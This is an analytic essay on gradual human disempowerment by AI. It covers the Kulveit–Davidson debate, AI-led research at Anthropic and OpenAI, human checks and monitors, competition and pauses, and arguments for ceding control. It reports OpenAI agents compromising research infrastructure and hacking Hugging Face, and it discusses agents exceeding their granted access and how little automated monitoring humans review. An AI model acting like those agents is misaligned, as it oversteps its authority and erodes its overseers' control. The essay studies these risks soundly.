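One argument is that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A strike costs an employer money, and a government can fall if its soldiers will not fire on a crowd. The possibility of refusal protects people even when nobody refuses. If machines did the work, funded the government and defended it, people could still vote and complain, but they could no longer stop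 anything by refusing to cooperate. Governments funded by oil already depend less than others on keeping their citizens productive and content.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. A company that no longer needs workers has more money to lobby against rules that protect them. If AI systems write most of what people read, citizens may come to see the change as normal, and politicians will feel less pressure to stop it.

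In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. He argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and the computers, and could have AI systems invest the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax anything above that. A small number of owners, executives and officials would probably hold most of the power.

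Davidson thinks this changes if AI is misaligned, meaning it does not reliably pursue what the people it serves want. He guesses that if engineers solve that problem, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A society that a few dozen people run with obedient machines does not meet the definition of full exclusion, because those people still make decisions, but for everyone else it would be almost the same.

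Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response*, a comment that started a long discussion. He pointed out that property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, so people without wages would have to rely on the state far more. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. Somebody answering on Kulveit's behalf gave what seems the better argument, that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Wages give people a second source of security, which Davidson's owners would not have.

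The two also disagree about whether people in charge would stay in charge. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution rather than the person who officially heads it, and presidents could end up like the British king. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, a revolution removed James II, and monarchs gave way without a fight only later. The objection is fair, because people who hold power usually notice when they are losing it, and many resist.

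Davidson therefore asked why presidents and chief executives would not foresee the danger and change their machines' goals, particularly if they had truthful AI advisers. One of the paper's authors replied that they might foresee it and accept it. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders accept such a bargain, others have to do the same to keep up. Davidson granted that competition could push people to hand decisions to misaligned AI, which is close to the argument in the four premises.

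He also thinks a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is true only if they keep the means to respond. A hospital that notices after 15 years that its software makes bad admissions decisions may no longer employ anyone who has done the job without it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociologist's objection that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks people will react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If people expect very powerful AI, they could therefore cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

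Jedlička is right that opposition belongs in any realistic forecast, and the political arguments of 2026 support him. But he doesn't show that opponents would win. His list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, in which early choices become too hard to change, and people's attachment to AI systems, both of which would work against the opponents.

### Handover and seizure

So far, the argument has concerned people who choose to give a machine a decision they have the authority to make. A machine could also seize a decision that nobody gave it. OpenAI discovered a small-scale case in July 2026. Its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, which shows that people could still stop what the agents were doing.

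Better security, monitoring and off switches are sensible protections against machines seizing decisions, but they do little to stop people from handing decisions over. A hospital manager who wants software to sort the patients will not switch it off. Preventing a handover that is bad for patients requires changing the manager's incentives, for instance by making the hospital pay for the software's mistakes.

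Many real cases will be harder to classify. Suppose a hospital lets its software book beds, then lets it reschedule operations to free more beds, then lets it discharge patients who meet certain criteria. A manager approved each step, but nobody decided that software should run the hospital. Handover can also make seizure easier. An agent given passwords and access to every system to do its job could use them to exceed its authority, and a company in a hurry may grant that access before testing the agent properly.

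### AI research as a test case

AI companies are a good test of the competition argument because they face strong rivals, few laws restrict how they organise research, and their staff know how to use the technology. If people keep control there, the pressure to hand decisions to machines may be weaker than it looks.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is level 4 on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works without any human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached level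 3 or 4, and none had reached level 5.

The 26% is therefore a share of work, not of the company's decisions, and a person still gave Claude the instruction for each task. But human supervision may be limited. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In August an automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. People therefore see about one flagged record in 2,000, and machines do almost all of the supervising.

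OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that "people still set our research priorities" and that people also judge which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its figures fit that claim. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every working day of a human researcher, but only a minimal fraction of the text they produced was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

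The amount of text that humans and agents each write is a poor measure of who decides. One sentence can cancel an experiment that takes 10,000 lines of code to carry out. If researchers increasingly choose from options that agents have drafted, the agents will influence research priorities long before they write most of the planning documents.

These figures support the premise about speed better than the one about cost. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, far more than most researchers earn in a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers, but it seems willing to spend heavily to get results sooner.

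Both companies are reporting on themselves, and they have reasons to skew their reports in either direction. A high figure impresses investors, while a statement that people are in charge reassures regulators. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also thought the report had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. People might then keep their formal role but have less and less time for each decision.

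Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, which the company considers unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, the path Anthropic believes it is on, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI improves itself without people. In the second future, each employee would direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now. Employees could still set goals and stop projects, but they could not know much about how their goals turned into results.

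### What slows the handover

Automating a decision is more likely to save a firm money if the firm does not have to pay for all the resulting mistakes. Suppose software saves a hospital $30 per patient but causes one more serious mistake in every 10,000 cases, each doing $500,000 worth of harm. The average harm is $50 per patient. If the hospital pays for all of it, automation loses $20 per patient. If most victims cannot prove what went wrong and the hospital pays for only a third, it gains about $13 per patient. Strict liability laws can therefore make automation a competitive disadvantage, at least where courts can identify the mistakes. Insurance also affects how much of the harm a firm pays for. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers wanted permission from American regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, which would leave firms to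 cover such losses themselves.

Laws can also directly require a human role. Examples are Europe's data protection rules and California's ban on letting AI alone make firing decisions. Such laws work best when every competitor has to obey them. A hospital can't gain an advantage over its neighbour by breaking a rule that inspectors enforce on both, but a country with strict rules may still lose business to one without them.

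Customers may insist on people too. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive announced that it was recruiting people again, so that customers could always reach a person. A company can therefore reverse a handover, at least for simple work that many people can still do, but this would be harder if people had lost the skills.

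Experts disagree about how much customers care about human control. Pew and Elon University collected their views in 2022, and Elon's *Credited Responses* (2023) lists the common themes. Some expected businesses to protect it because the market would demand it. Others thought people value convenience more and would go on letting systems they don't understand decide for them. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can change a search engine's default settings but rarely do. Klarna's customers wanted a person when they had a problem, which is different from wanting a person to make every decision about them.

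In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect a slow handover. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from adopting those products, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. For instance, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases at one hospital. They think controlling AI systems will become a growing part of people's work, and that firms will suffer if they deploy poorly controlled ones.

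The argument that adoption will be slow is convincing for hospitals and courts. It is less convincing for AI companies, where the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Software firms don't have to rebuild a factory to use an agent, and their product is already digital. Slow adoption also delays a handover without preventing it, just as factories were slow to switch to electricity but eventually did.

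### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

In 2026 some of the companies under the most competitive pressure deliberately slowed down. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

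OpenAI's pause shows that people can still interrupt the process, but its effect was limited. In August the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because early evidence suggested the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that whenever someone restricts one use of computing power, it will move to other uses.

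In a hypothetical example, two companies decide each year whether to keep a slow human check on their research. A table of invented profits for the first company shows why it hesitates to slow down alone.

| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the check | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops it | 14 | 7 |

Each company earns more by dropping the check, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

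Davidson is optimistic because the companies and governments involved will deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each company keeps the check until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A company that breaks the arrangement gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. It has nothing to gain overall if the chance of the rivalry continuing for another year is always at least 57%. If the rival needs two years to notice, the chance has to be at least 76%. Cooperation therefore depends on how easily each side can monitor the other. It also breaks down if one year's lead is enough to win permanently, because the winner then faces no later losses. Many people in AI companies believe they are in such a race, and that belief alone could prevent cooperation.

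Anthropic's proposal follows this logic. The Next Web reports that the company wants a verifiable global way to slow or pause development, because a pause by one company would only change who leads. *AI 2040*, a more ambitious plan from the non-profit AI Futures Project, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group stresses that this is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

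### The case for ceding control

Some people who expect machines to take over think this could be good. Davidson points out that human decision makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He argues that refusing to let an AI decide could be a grave mistake if it were more capable and better motivated than humans. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

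*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander wants people to survive and do well, but a smaller group that Teslo describes would accept human extinction as long as something better took our place.

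Teslo objects that nobody knows how to verify that such an AI is benevolent. She also asks when most of humanity would consent to the arrangement, what democracy would mean under it, and how people could still be useful to one another. Consent is a serious problem for Alexander's proposal because the people who build the AI would be giving away a future that also belongs to everyone else. A worldwide vote might answer this objection for the voters, but not for later generations, who could never reverse the decision. The comparison with children fails because the arrangement is permanent, whereas parents decide for a ten-year-old so that she can eventually decide for herself.

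The value of handing decisions to an AI depends a great deal on whether people could take control back. Suppose an irrevocable handover is worth 100 if the AI is benevolent and 0 if it is not. A reversible handover is worth 90 with a benevolent AI, because people sometimes interfere with good decisions, and 60 with a bad one, because they can stop it before it does too much damage. The irrevocable handover is then better only if the chance that the AI is benevolent exceeds 86%. If a bad AI would do enough harm to make the irrevocable handover worth −1,000, that chance has to exceed 99%.

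A defender of handover could reply that the reversible option does not exist, because people may be unable to control a superintelligence whatever they decide. That would be a reason not to build one until they could control it. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative, since he thought nobody could stop superintelligence. He was predicting what people will do, which is no reason to think the result would be good.

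### Forecasts and what they asked

Forecasts about machines taking over often concern what machines will be able to do rather than what people will let them do. Herbert Simon's failed 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work was of this kind. He still expected people to keep working, because comparative advantage would decide who did what. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 routine decisions or write ten reports, and a person can make one decision or write one report. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten decisions for every report and the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for her to write reports. Comparative advantage protects people only while machines are scarce, because her employer will buy another machine if it costs less than her salary.

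In the best-known survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them in late 2023 when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. They also asked when the same would be true of every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. The table shows the combined answers.

| Machines will be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
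|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the questions were worded. The earlier date also moved 13 years closer between two surveys about a year apart, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

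Even the later date is a forecast of what will be feasible, not of when people will stop working or making decisions. For both questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Their answers therefore exclude arguments for keeping humans involved on grounds of legitimacy or dignity.

A canvass by Pew and Elon University was more closely related to control. Between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the organisers asked experts whether AI systems would be designed by 2035 to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Fifty-six percent said no. The other 44% said they hoped or expected that AI systems would be designed this way, so some of them may have been expressing a wish. The organisers had invited people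 with an interest in the subject, so the result does not represent experts in general.

The question was also about whether systems would be designed to make human control easy. A bank customer who can get a human decision only after three letters and a phone call is not easily in control, but she is not excluded either. People can also believe they are in control when they are not. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who took part, thought this would be the most common situation in 2035. People would choose freely from the options on the screen, but a system would have selected those options.
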